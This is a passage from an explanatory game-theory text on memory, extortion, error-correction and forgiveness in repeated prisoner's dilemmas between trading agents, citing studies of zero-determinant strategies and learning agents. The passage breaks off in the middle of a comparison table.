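An agent can sometimes manage with less memory than its partner. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, prove that if player A responds only to player B's last n moves, B has a best reply that depends only on B's own last n − 1 moves. The proof requires an additive game, in which each player's payoff is the sum of an amount set by its own move and an amount set by its partner's. The donation game is additive because a player loses c by cooperating and gains b when its partner cooperates.

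The proof uses the fact that a best reply without randomness eventually repeats a loop of moves. If the loop passes twice through the same last n − 1 moves and continues differently each time, B can cut it there into two shorter loops. In an additive game, the payoff from the long loop is a weighted average of the payoffs from the short ones, so at least one short loop is no worse. B can keep cutting until the last n − 1 moves are enough to determine the next one. For n = 3, this reduces the number of replies to check from 256 to 16.

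The result fails for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are not additive because T + S is 5 while R + P is 4. Against generous tit-for-tat, as shown earlier, alternating beats steady cooperation when the forgiveness probability q is above 1/3. It also beats always defecting, which earns 1 + 4q, when q is below 0.6. Between those two values, B must remember its own last move to earn the most.

### When extra memory does help

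B may as well delete everything A doesn't keep, but only if long-run average payoffs are all that matter, A never changes its strategy, and B already knows that strategy.

The restriction to long-run averages matters least, because the theorems of Levínský and colleagues and of LaPorte and colleagues also cover dealings that may end after any round. But the theorems show only that expected payoffs are equal, and a firm that dislikes uncertainty may still prefer a regular pattern to a coin toss with the same average payoff.

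The assumption that A's strategy is fixed is a more serious limitation. If A learns from B's behaviour, A's strategy this week depends on all the past behaviour A has learned from, even if the strategy itself looks back only one round. Press and Dyson mention that a player could adjust a memory-one strategy according to some feature of the opponent's last 1,000 moves. That player would not have a short memory in the sense the theorem requires.

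Suppose A always delivers properly, but its operator reviews the account every ten weeks and makes A defect permanently if B cheated more than twice in that period. Between reviews, A's memory length is 0. If B keeps track of the week and cheats exactly twice in each period, it averages 3.4 points a week. If B remembers only the previous week, it can't reliably cheat exactly twice per period. It can cooperate every week for 3 points, alternate and fail the first review, or cheat at random and eventually fail a review.

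The assumption that B knows A's strategy will seldom hold with a new partner. Even the memory-one replacement in the theorem depends on A's strategy. If A always cooperates, a B that cheats every fourth week cheats after one in every three weeks of mutual cooperation, so the coin would need a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Press and Dyson note that B has to play or simulate the game long enough to find the right averages.

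A longer record helps B work out what kind of partner it has. Suppose A forgives a defection with probability 0.2 or 0.5, and B doesn't know which. B's best reply is to cooperate in the first case and to alternate between cooperating and defecting in the second. If B runs a single test and calls A lenient whenever A forgives, it is wrong 20 per cent of the time when the probability is 0.2 and half the time when it is 0.5. If B runs ten tests and calls A lenient when A forgives at least four times, those error rates fall to 12 and 17 per cent respectively. Once B is confident, it can keep the conclusion and delete the individual results, provided that A doesn't change.

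Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, studied a related case, in which one strategy plays against two different partners. They drew 152 random pairs of memory-one opponents and searched for the best single memory-one strategy against each pair. They then searched for the best strategy that used the opponent's first two moves as well as both players' last moves. In matches of 500 rounds, the strategy with more memory never did worse and often did better. The opponents had only one round of memory each, so Press and Dyson's theorem rules out any long-run advantage from longer memory against either one alone. The opening moves probably helped the strategy tell the two opponents apart. Both searches were numerical and may have missed the optimum, so the result is good evidence but not a proof.

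### Recognising one's own kind

Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, accept the theorem for a single pair of players but object that in an evolving population, a strategy also has to do well against its own copies.

Adami and Hintze illustrate this with a zero-determinant strategy, a type that can fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. This one holds every opponent to an average of 2 points. It earns about 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, so it wins every match between them. But its copies earn only 2 against each other, while win-stay, lose-shift earns 3 against itself. When Adami and Hintze let the more successful strategy spread, win-stay, lose-shift drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction, whatever the initial proportions.

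Press and Dyson's replacement strategy preserves B's payoff against A, but not necessarily against a copy of B. Stewart and Plotkin make this point in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), although they otherwise rely on the theorem. In the earlier example, the agent that cheats every fourth week and its coin-tossing replacement both earn 2.75 points against tit-for-tat. But two of the original agents, cheating in step with each other, average 2.5 points, while two replacements average about 2.57 if they cooperate after mutual defection.

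Adami and Hintze argue that agents with a long-memory strategy can use this difference to recognise each other. Averaging removes the pattern in B's moves, but a partner with enough memory can look for it. Against tit-for-tat, the coin-tossing agent waits exactly four weeks between cheats only a quarter of the time, so the chance of three such gaps in a row is 1 in 64. An agent that sees them can be fairly sure its partner isn't tossing coins. It could then cooperate with agents that share its strategy and treat all others more harshly.

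To estimate how much recognition helps, Adami and Hintze gave their zero-determinant players a visible tag so that they could recognise and cooperate with each other. These players lose to unconditional defectors without the tag, but take over with it if they start as more than 20 per cent of the population. If the defectors can also recognise and cooperate with each other, the threshold rises to 69 per cent. Adami and Hintze expect any such advantage to be short-lived, since other strategies can evolve to imitate the tag. They did not build or test a strategy that recognises copies of itself through memory alone.

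Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, provide evidence that such strategies can arise. They paired 164 strategies in simulated populations of 2 to 14 players, in which higher earners were more likely to produce copies. Two strategies that the researchers had trained to take over populations developed "handshakes" that nobody had programmed. One of them cooperates twice, defects once, and then cooperates only if its partner has made the same moves. In a population of 14, it eliminated a single newcomer 99.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 93 per cent for a strategy with no advantage. The only strategy that did better also used a handshake, which its designers had programmed.

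A handshake requires an early defection, which provokes partners that retaliate. The best strategies for invading a population were therefore generally cooperative ones that did not defect first. No memory-one strategy was in the top five for populations of more than three. These rankings depend on which strategies the library contained, and Knight and colleagues did not test in this experiment how mistakes affect handshakes. For a single purchasing agent, recognition is useful only if many of its partners run the same program. Recognition takes very little storage, because after the opening rounds the agent only needs to record whether the partner passed the handshake.

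### Why players with fewer options can win

An agent may have trouble finding a good strategy even when one exists. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of players that learn by trial and error in an endlessly repeated donation game. Unconditional players choose one probability of cooperating, reactive players choose two, and memory-one players choose four.

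Both players start with random strategies. At each step, one of them tries a random alternative from the strategies it is allowed. It switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))), where π is the payoff of the old strategy and π′ is the payoff of the new one. The strength of selection, β, determines how much payoffs influence the choice. When β is 0, the player switches half the time regardless of payoffs, and when β is very large, the player almost never accepts a worse strategy.

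When b was 1 and β was 100, reactive players earned more than their memory-one partners at every cost tested, from 0.1 to 0.9. At a cost of 0.2, the reactive player averaged 0.402 and the memory-one player 0.377. But two memory-one players learning together earned 0.478 each, compared with 0.382 for two reactive players and 0.040 for two unconditional ones. When β was 1, unconditional players beat both other kinds. Memory-one players beat both other kinds only when β was 1,000 and the cost was 0.1.

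The next table gives the average payoffs for the player on the left when the cost of cooperation is high (0.6) and selection is fairly weak (β = 10).

| | Memory-one partner | Reactive partner |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-one player | 0.154 | 0.106 |
| Reactive player | 0.184 | 0.140 |

These numbers themselves form a prisoner's dilemma. A player earns more by being reactive whichever kind of partner it has, but two reactive players earn less than two memory-one players. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma. When they let the more successful kinds of player multiply, the population became entirely reactive, even when they included unconditional players. When the selection strength β was 10 or less, memory-one players never became established, whatever the cost of cooperation. They could persist when selection was stronger and that cost was low.

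Schmid and colleagues attribute the memory-one player's losses to the search for a strategy, since that player can use any reactive strategy. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities, which usually produce a middling rate of cooperation when chosen at random. Strategies with only one or two probabilities more often produce nearly full cooperation or defection. When cooperation is hard to sustain, the player that finds defection sooner has the advantage.

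To test this explanation, the researchers drew four random numbers for every player and averaged them to get the one or two that the simpler players needed. Simpler players then no longer found extreme strategies more easily, memory-one players won, and the dilemma disappeared. When the simpler players instead kept the most extreme of the numbers, their advantage returned. The dilemma also weakened when players sometimes imitated their partners instead of experimenting.

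In experiments with people cited by Schmid and colleagues, however, an extra memorisation task led players to use simpler strategies or play less strategically, and they did worse in repeated games. The task left their options unchanged but made it harder for them to use what they knew about their partner.

In the simulations, longer memory puts a learner at a disadvantage because it has more strategies to search, not because it stores more information. An agent whose operator fixes a good decision rule in advance doesn't have this problem. An agent that learns by trial and error could keep a long record to identify its partners and still choose among only a few rules.

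## Extortion and other ways to exploit an agent

A partner can exploit an agent that learns by trial and error. It behaves so that the agent earns more each time the agent becomes more cooperative, but the partner takes most of the gain. Press and Dyson call this extortion. The partner needs to remember only the previous round, and by their theorem on shorter memories, the agent cannot escape by keeping a longer record.

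### How a zero-determinant strategy works

Extortion relies on a zero-determinant strategy, which lets one agent unilaterally fix a linear relation between both agents' long-run payoffs. This result can be derived from the transition matrix for memory-one strategies.

1. Add the matrix's first two columns, which cover the outcomes in which A cooperates. The first row gives p₁q₁ + p₁(1 − q₁) = p₁, and the other rows give p₂, p₃ and p₄. B's probabilities cancel out.
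2. Let v(CC), v(CD), v(DC) and v(DD) be the long-run shares of weeks with each outcome. Since vM = v, it follows that p₁v(CC) + p₂v(CD) + p₃v(DC) + p₄v(DD) = v(CC) + v(CD). Both sides equal the share of weeks in which A cooperates.
3. Moving everything to the left gives (p₁ − 1)v(CC) + (p₂ − 1)v(CD) + p₃v(DC) + p₄v(DD) = 0.
4. A controls all four numbers in front of the shares. If A makes them proportional to some quantity that depends on the week's outcome, that quantity must average zero in the long run, whatever B does.

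Suppose A wants its gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times B's. Then (A's payoff − 1) − 3 × (B's payoff − 1) must average zero. The table shows how to turn this condition into a strategy.

| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's payoff minus 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| B's payoff minus 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| First row minus 3 × second row | −4 | −13 | 7 | 0 |
| Divided by 26 | −2/13 | −1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |
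| A's probability of cooperating | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |

The last row adds 1 in the first two columns because step 3 subtracts 1 there. Press and Dyson use this strategy as their example of an extortion factor of 3. Any divisor of 13 or more would give valid probabilities and the same factor.

Press and Dyson found these strategies by writing the payoffs as determinants, one of which A can set to zero. The shorter derivation above uses Akin's lemma, which *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (Ueda, 2020) extends to strategies that remember two rounds.

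With a factor of 1 and a divisor of 5, the same method gives tit-for-tat, which keeps the two agents' long-run payoffs equal. A can also fix B's payoff at any value from 1 to 3. For instance, the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) gives every partner an average payoff of exactly 2. But A cannot fix its own payoff in this way.

*Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) notes that earlier work assumed long-run averages converge. The relation holds approximately even over a limited period. Over N weeks, the expected average of the expression in step 3 is at most 1/N away from zero, because the weekly changes in A's cooperation add up to the difference between its starting and ending levels. In the example, A's expected gain differs from three times B's by at most 26/N points a week.

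### Why the victim cooperates

If B always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. Step 3 then becomes −4v(CC) + 7v(DC) = 0, so 7/11 of weeks are CC and 4/11 are DC. B averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11 ≈ 1.91 points, and A averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11 ≈ 3.73 points. A's gain above 1 is 30/11 and B's is 10/11.

B has no better reply than to cooperate every week. If B cooperates with the same probability q every week, A cooperates in 7q/(13 − 2q) of weeks. B's average payoff is then 1 − q + 7q(4 − q)/(13 − 2q), which keeps rising as q goes from 0 to 1.

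| How often B cooperates | Never | 25% | 50% | 75% | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's average payoff | 1 | 1.28 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 1.91 |
| A's average payoff | 1 | 1.83 | 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.73 |

Press and Dyson also tested partners that could adjust all four of their probabilities. They set the extortion factor to 5, let B take small steps that raised its own payoff, and varied which probabilities changed most easily. In every run, B ended up with the payoff it gets from full cooperation, 1.59 points, while A earned 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. Raising the factor further helps A less and less, because A's payoff can never exceed 4⅓. It also pushes B's payoff towards 1, which leaves B with almost no reason to cooperate.

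An agent is therefore at risk if it adjusts its behaviour to its own recent payoffs without considering what its partner is doing. Press and Dyson call such an agent an evolutionary player. They contrast it with a player that has a theory of mind, meaning it considers that its partner may have a strategy and may change it. For that player, extortion resembles the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing.

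Trained neural networks can have the same weakness. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against random memory-one strategies. The agents learned to identify their opponent's strategy during a match and find the best response to it. When the researchers froze one of these agents' weights and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, similarly found that a language-model agent can steer a partner that treats it as a fixed part of the environment.

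When Weis and colleagues then trained two such extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative. Two extortioners with fixed strategies could not do this, since they hold each other to 1 point. Agents trained from the start against a mixture of learners and fixed strategies also learned to cooperate. But when the researchers told the agents at the start of each match whom they faced, the agents ended up defecting.

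### Recognising extortion and refusing it

A record of B's own payoffs would not reveal the extortion in this example, because it would show B earning more when it cooperates more, which looks like progress. A count of A's good deliveries would help little more, because A cooperates in 64 per cent of weeks with a partner that always cooperates, and a careless supplier might do the same.

To tell the two apart, B needs both agents' moves, in order. Careless mistakes would be equally common after every outcome, but this extortioner cooperates 85 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and only 27 per cent of the time after a week in which it alone defected. B's record must also include some weeks in which B defected, to show how A responds. B can test for extortion most directly by working out both payoffs from the moves and comparing them over periods in which B cooperated at different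 rates. If A's gain above 1 is always about three times B's, A is probably extorting.

If B refuses by always defecting, both agents earn 1 point a week. B immediately loses 10/11 of a point a week compared with accepting extortion, and A loses 30/11. If A eventually gives in and both agents cooperate every week, B earns 12/11 more a week than it did under extortion, so ten weeks of cooperation make up for twelve weeks of refusal. If A's strategy is fixed and nobody is watching the results, B will never recover the loss.

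An agent can refuse extortion without recognising it. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, points out that tit-for-tat does this automatically. Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' payoffs equal, while the extortioner keeps its own gain above 1 at three times its partner's. Both conditions can hold only if each player earns 1.

### Why extortion often fails

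Shulman describes a tournament of about 20 strategies that Stewart and Plotkin ran in 2012. An extortioner with a factor of 2 won more matches but scored fewer total points than any other strategy except always defecting. A generous zero-determinant strategy did slightly better overall than generous tit-for-tat.

Generous zero-determinant strategies use the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 as the baseline instead of 1. With a factor of 2, whenever B's average falls short of 3, A's falls short by twice as much. The method above gives (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) as one such strategy. If B always defects against it, B averages 1.89 points and A averages 0.78. B scores more than A but would have earned 3 by cooperating.

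In *From extortion to generosity*, Stewart and Plotkin show that this modest approach succeeds in populations, partly because generous players earn the full reward for cooperation when they play copies of themselves. But a strategy can be too generous. When payoffs only weakly affect which strategies spread, selection does not favour replacing a generous zero-determinant strategy whose factor is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1), where N is the population size. This limit is 1.97 for 100 players and approaches 2 in larger populations.

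Stewart and Plotkin also simulated evolution across all memory-one strategies, using a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Except in very small populations, players spent more than 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as chance would predict. Extortioners were common only in very small populations. A single buyer and seller are closer to a very small population, so these results are less reassuring for an agent with one important partner than for one that competes in a large market.

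*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested extortion in such pairs with human players. Sixty first-year biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a computer program that used one of four zero-determinant strategies. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, and nobody told the students what kind of opponent they faced or how many rounds there would be.

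| Program | Factor | Students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 1.5 | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 16 | 23.7 cents |

Both extortioners earned more than the students they played against but less than the generous programs. If the students had always cooperated, the strong extortioner would have earned about 37 cents a round, nearly twice what it did earn. Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against the extortioners and 68 per cent against the generous programs. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. Against the extortioners, it rose only from 30 to 40 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and a third of these students never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

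Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of participants said fairness had influenced them. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that slow learning explains the result, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives.

The students may not have detected extortion, however. They cooperated in 81 per cent of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22 per cent after it had defected, which alone would make them cooperate less with a program that defects often. In the first round, too, the extortionate programs always defected and the generous ones cooperated. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment of this kind and concludes that people's pursuit of their own payoffs cannot fully explain how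 they adapt.

Resistance does not always change the extortioner's behaviour. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) describes an experiment in which some human players could win a €10 bonus for outcompeting others. Those who extorted their partners did not become more cooperative when the partners punished them. They earned less from the game than generous players, but the bonus more than made up for it. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that extortion readily emerges when one player has more power than the other. A large buyer with many small suppliers is in a similar position to the stronger player.

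### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reverse the usual setup by fixing the victim's strategy and letting the extortioner adjust. They call a strategy unbending if an extortioner playing against it earns less by demanding more. Against such a strategy, the extortioner does best with an extortion factor of 1, which gives both sides the same payoff.

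Generous zero-determinant strategies have this property. Suppose B uses one with a factor of 2 against an extortioner, A. Each agent enforces its own linear relation between their payoffs, so the payoffs must be where the two lines cross.

| A's extortion factor | Close to 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's average payoff | Close to 3 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 2.2 |
| B's average payoff | Close to 3 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.4 |

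Another example is PSO Gambler, a strategy that researchers produced with an optimisation algorithm. Its probabilities are (1, 0.5217, 0, 0.1205). Against an extortioner with a factor of 2, it earns about 1.5 points a week and the extortioner earns 2.0. If the extortioner raises its factor to 3, the payoffs fall to about 1.3 and 1.9.

Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only when T + S is less than 2P. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't meet this condition. With them, an extortioner playing against win-stay, lose-shift can raise its average payoff from 2.25 to 2.36 by increasing its extortion factor from 2 to 3. An agent that recovers well from mistakes may therefore still be worth extorting.

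An unbending agent earns less while the extortion lasts. A partner that always cooperated with the factor-2 extortioner would earn 2.25 points a week, about 0.75 more than PSO Gambler. Chen and Fu acknowledge that players may fail to recognise extortion in time or give up resisting, and they cite evidence that people give up when they know the extortioner is a preprogrammed computer. An operator can prevent its agent from giving up by fixing the agent's strategy. But if the extortioner's operator has done the same, neither agent will change its strategy and both will keep losing points.

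### Friendly rivals and the second round of memory

An unbending agent can still earn less than its partner. A friendly rival is an agent that cooperates fully with its copies and, when mistakes are rare, never earns less than its partner in the long run. It needs to remember at least two rounds, as trying to build one with a single round of memory shows.

The agent must cooperate after CC, or its copies would not keep cooperating. It must defect after DD, or a partner that always defects could collect 5 points whenever the agent tried to restart cooperation. It must also defect after CD, or a partner could cheat, cooperate for a week and cheat again without being punished. That leaves only the move after DC, when the agent alone defected. If it cooperates, the strategy is tit-for-tat, and one accidental defection between copies makes them retaliate in turn. If it defects, the strategy is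 grim trigger, and after one such accident the copies never cooperate again.

Choosing at random does not solve the problem. To avoid being outscored, the agent's probabilities of cooperating after CD and after DC must add up to no more than 1. With that limit, two copies of the agent will fall into mutual defection after an accident at least as often as they return to mutual cooperation, and only another accident can end the defection.

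An agent that remembers two rounds can recognize its own mistake, because it can see that both sides were cooperating until it defected. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) uses this in a strategy called TFT-ATFT. The agent normally plays tit-for-tat. After its own mistake, it does the opposite of its partner's last move until mutual cooperation returns or the partner defects twice in a row while the agent cooperates.

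Suppose two agents use this strategy and B ships the wrong grade by accident. The outcomes, with A's move first, are CD, DD, DC and then CC. In week 1, A punishes B, and B defects again because it does the opposite of A's last move. In week 2, A copies that defection, but B cooperates and takes the loss. Both cooperate in week 3. Each agent earned 6 points over the three disturbed weeks, so neither gained from the accident. A partner cannot trigger B's conciliatory moves at will, since they follow only from B's own mistakes.

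According to *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, only 8 of the 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies are friendly rivals. The paper proposes CAPRI, a strategy based on the last three rounds. It punishes a single defection once, accepts one punishment for its own mistakes, and defects whenever the recent history fits none of its rules for cooperating. Murase and Baek found that friendly rivals played a minor role in simulations of a single mixed population. They became dominant when players competed within small groups and occasionally copied strategies from other groups.

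If A used CAPRI's rules but remembered only two rounds instead of three, B could exploit it by cheating, accepting A's punishment and cheating again immediately. A's record would no longer include the first offence. It would show only A's defection followed by B's, as if B were punishing A for a mistake, so A would cooperate. The outcomes would repeat as CC, CD, DC, CD, with an average of 3.25 points for B and 2 for A.

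### Waiting for the record to expire

The same trick works on a larger scale when a retention rule deletes entries after a fixed time. A partner can cheat, wait for the entry to disappear while behaving well or staying away, and then cheat again.

Suppose A tolerates one defection in the last n weeks, so that an accident does not end the relationship. B can then defect once every n weeks and cooperate in between, and A will never respond. B averages 3 + 2/n points and A averages 3 − 3/n.

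| Weeks on record, n | 4 | 10 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's average payoff | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.04 |
| A's average payoff | 2.25 | 2.7 | 2.94 |

A longer record reduces the damage but leaves the cheating profitable. A small chance of punishment can make it unprofitable. If A defects with probability r in every week that has one defection on record, B gains nothing from this plan when r is at least 2/(3n + 1), which is about 6.5 per cent for a record of n = 10 weeks.

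A stricter agent might refuse all trade with B while any defection remains on record. Cheating earns B 2 extra points once, but then B can't trade with A for n weeks. If B can earn w points a week elsewhere, it loses n(3 − w) points over that time, so B gains from cheating when w is more than 3 − 2/n. With a ten-week record, B needs to earn more than 2.8 points a week elsewhere. If other buyers are as good as A, B loses nothing during those weeks, and no expiry period is long enough to deter it.

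If A deletes entries after 30 days but orders from B only every five weeks, the record is always empty when the next order is due. B can then cheat on every order and collect 5 points each time.

### Returning under a new identity

B can also escape its record by returning under another name. Suppose A cooperates with every new partner but never again with a name that has cheated it. If B keeps one name, it earns 5 points once by cheating and at most 1 a week afterwards. If B instead takes a new name each week and loses f points each time, it averages 5 − f points a week, while A averages 0. B then does better than it would by trading honestly whenever f is less than 2. If f is 0.5, for example, B averages 4.5.

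B may prefer to use each name for m weeks, cooperating until the last week and then cheating. Its average is then 3 + (2 − f)/m, so the plan beats steady cooperation only if f, the number of points B gives up for each new name, is still below 2. A longer memory does not change that threshold, because each new name starts with an empty record even if A keeps every delivery on file for five years.

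A can protect itself by making newcomers earn its trust. For example, it could defect in the first week with any new partner and cooperate afterwards only if the partner cooperated then. A partner that changes its name after each fraud would then earn 0 and 5 in alternate weeks, or 2.5 on average, even if names were free. An honest newcomer would lose 3 points once, a tenth of what it could expect from a relationship lasting ten weeks on average. The rule fails if both agents use it, because each sees the other defect in the first week and neither ever starts to cooperate.

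## Errors, retaliation spirals and forgiveness

An agent that punishes cheating will also punish some accidents, because a wrong shipment looks the same to the buyer whether or not the supplier meant it. Game theorists call such accidents noise, whether a player carries out a move wrongly or the other player observes it wrongly. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, call the probability of an accident the noise level. The examples below use a noise level of 1 per cent for each agent in each week, so a pair that trades weekly has its first accident after about 50 weeks on average. In Nowak's simulations, about the same level of randomness in every choice is enough to make populations less efficient in some games.

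### How one mistake spreads

If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat agents defects by mistake, they start taking turns punishing each other. Only another mistake can break this pattern, and it is as likely to lead to constant defection as to restore cooperation. Suppose A is about to defect and B is about to cooperate. If A cooperates by mistake, they go back to cooperating. If B defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another mistake sets them taking turns again.

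This is why the pair averages only 2.25 points however rare accidents are. Each phase lasts about 50 weeks at a noise level of 1 per cent and about 500 at 0.1 per cent, but in both cases the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half taking turns to defect and a quarter in mutual defection. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two agents would do just as well by tossing a coin every week. Rarer accidents help a pair that trades for a limited time. At 0.1 per cent, a pair has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 50 weeks without an accident.

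A longer memory does not necessarily steady the relationship. Suppose each agent defects if its partner defected in any of the last n weeks. With n = 1, this is tit-for-tat. The table shows what happens when B defects by accident, with A's move listed first.

| Weeks remembered | Accident | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CD | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| 2 or more | CD | DC | DD | DD | DD |

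In week 1, A punishes B while B still cooperates. In week 2, A still has B's accident on record and B now has A's punishment on record, so both defect. From then on, each week of punishment adds a new entry before the old one expires. With n = 2, the agents return to cooperation only if at least four errors fall within four weeks, which happens roughly once in 20 million weeks. The first accident effectively ends cooperation, and the long-run average drops from 2.25 points to about 1.

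The longer window does harm because the rule tolerates no defections. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that noise ruins grim trigger in the same way. All-or-none agents also remember several rounds, but they recover because they cooperate again after a run of mutual defection.

### Counting before judging

A longer record helps when the rule is tolerant. Suppose A wants to distinguish a careful partner, which defects by accident in 1 per cent of weeks, from a cheat, which defects in 10 per cent. A cooperates throughout a trial period, counts its partner's defections and ends the relationship if the count reaches a threshold. The binomial distribution gives the chance that A will drop a careful partner and the chance that it will keep a cheat.

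| Weeks counted | Defections needed to condemn | Careful partner condemned | Cheat missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0% | 81% |
| 20 | 2 | 1.7% | 39% |
| 40 | 3 | 0.7% | 22% |
| 80 | 4 | 0.9% | 3.5% |

With only two weeks of history, an agent can't tell a careful partner from a cheat at any threshold. Requiring two defections instead of one would almost never condemn a careful partner, but it would miss 99 per cent of cheats. With 80 weeks of history, a threshold of four defections separates the two well.

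These error rates depend on which defections A counts. If A also errs in 1 per cent of weeks and a careful partner answers each error with one defection, that partner defects in about 2 per cent of weeks. A's chance of wrongly condemning it over 80 weeks then rises from 0.9 to 7.5 per cent. A should therefore exclude defections it provoked, which it can do only if it also records its own moves.

A small error rate also adds up when A repeats the test. At 0.9 per cent per review, a careful partner lasts about 115 reviews on average, or 9,200 rounds. That is 177 years of weekly trade, but less than a week for agents that deal once a minute. A partner that cheats just below the threshold, as described earlier, earns only 3.075 points a week here.

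### How much generosity is safe

Generous tit-for-tat needs no long count, because forgiving at random ends a spiral by chance. If its forgiveness probability q is too high, however, cheating pays. The earlier comparison for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 works for any prisoner's dilemma and gives two conditions:

1. Defecting every other week gains B nothing if q ≤ (2R − T − S)/(R − S), which is 1/3 here.
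2. Defecting every week gains B nothing if q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here.

The lower figure is the limit, so A can forgive at most a third of defections. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same value. If dealings continue each week with probability δ, later punishment counts for less and the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3δ). For a relationship that lasts ten weeks on average, the limit is 26 per cent.

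Most of the benefit comes well before the limit:

| Chance of forgiving, q | 0 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for two such agents, with 1% noise | 2.25 | 2.91 | 2.97 | 2.98 |
| Average for a partner that defects every other week | 2.5 | 2.65 | 3 | 3.25 |

Forgiving one defection in ten recovers nearly all the points that tit-for-tat loses to errors. Forgiving half of defections instead of a third adds 0.01 points and makes cheating profitable. Molander likewise concluded that some unconditional generosity corrects tit-for-tat's problem with errors without exposing the player to exploitation.

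### Contrition

With generosity, the injured side ends the cycle of retaliation. The side that made the mistake can end it instead by accepting one punishment without retaliating. To do this, an agent must keep track of who was at fault.

Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, gives each player a good or bad standing. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts it in bad standing, unless the defection was a justified punishment, meaning that the player was in good standing and its partner was not. A player using this strategy cooperates unless it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing.

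Suppose B ships the wrong grade by accident, which puts it in bad standing. The next week, A justifiably defects, and B restores its standing by cooperating. Both cooperate the week after. The outcomes are CD, DC and CC, and each agent earns 5 points over the two disturbed weeks instead of 6.

Tracking standing takes one extra bit for each player, and a list of recent moves can't replace that bit. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that when two players take turns defecting for a long time, only the one that defected first is in bad standing, and that first defection may be too old to appear on the list.

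Contrition did well in their simulations, which started with populations of unconditional defectors and randomly introduced new strategies that took standing into account. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 of 100 runs with T set to 5.5, and in 71 with T set to 3.5. But players in these runs made errors only in carrying out their moves.

Contrition works only when both sides' records agree about who was at fault, so it can't resolve errors of observation. Suppose B delivers the right grade but A's inspection system logs the wrong one. A defects to punish B. B knows it delivered properly, so it treats the defection as unprovoked and punishes A, which A counts as a second offence. Each agent considers itself in good standing, and they take turns retaliating, earning an average of 2.5 points, until another error breaks the pattern.

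Win-stay, lose-shift doesn't depend on such agreement. After the same inspection error, A defects, then both defect, then both cooperate. Boerlijst and colleagues also describe a more cautious version, Prudent Pavlov, which resumes cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It privately tags its own defections, ignores the partner's standing and recovers from both kinds of error.

### What each remedy costs

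Tit-for-two-tats is even more lenient, because it ignores any single defection. The next table compares it with the other rules when B ships the wrong grade by accident. The pair loses 1 point in a week when one agent defects, because they earn 5 between them instead of 6, and loses 4 points in a week when both defect. The last two columns give B's average if it cheats on purpose.

| Both agents use | After the accident | Points the pair loses | Average with 1% noise | B cheats every other week | B cheats every week |
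|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | CD, CC | 1 | 2.99 | 4 | 1 |
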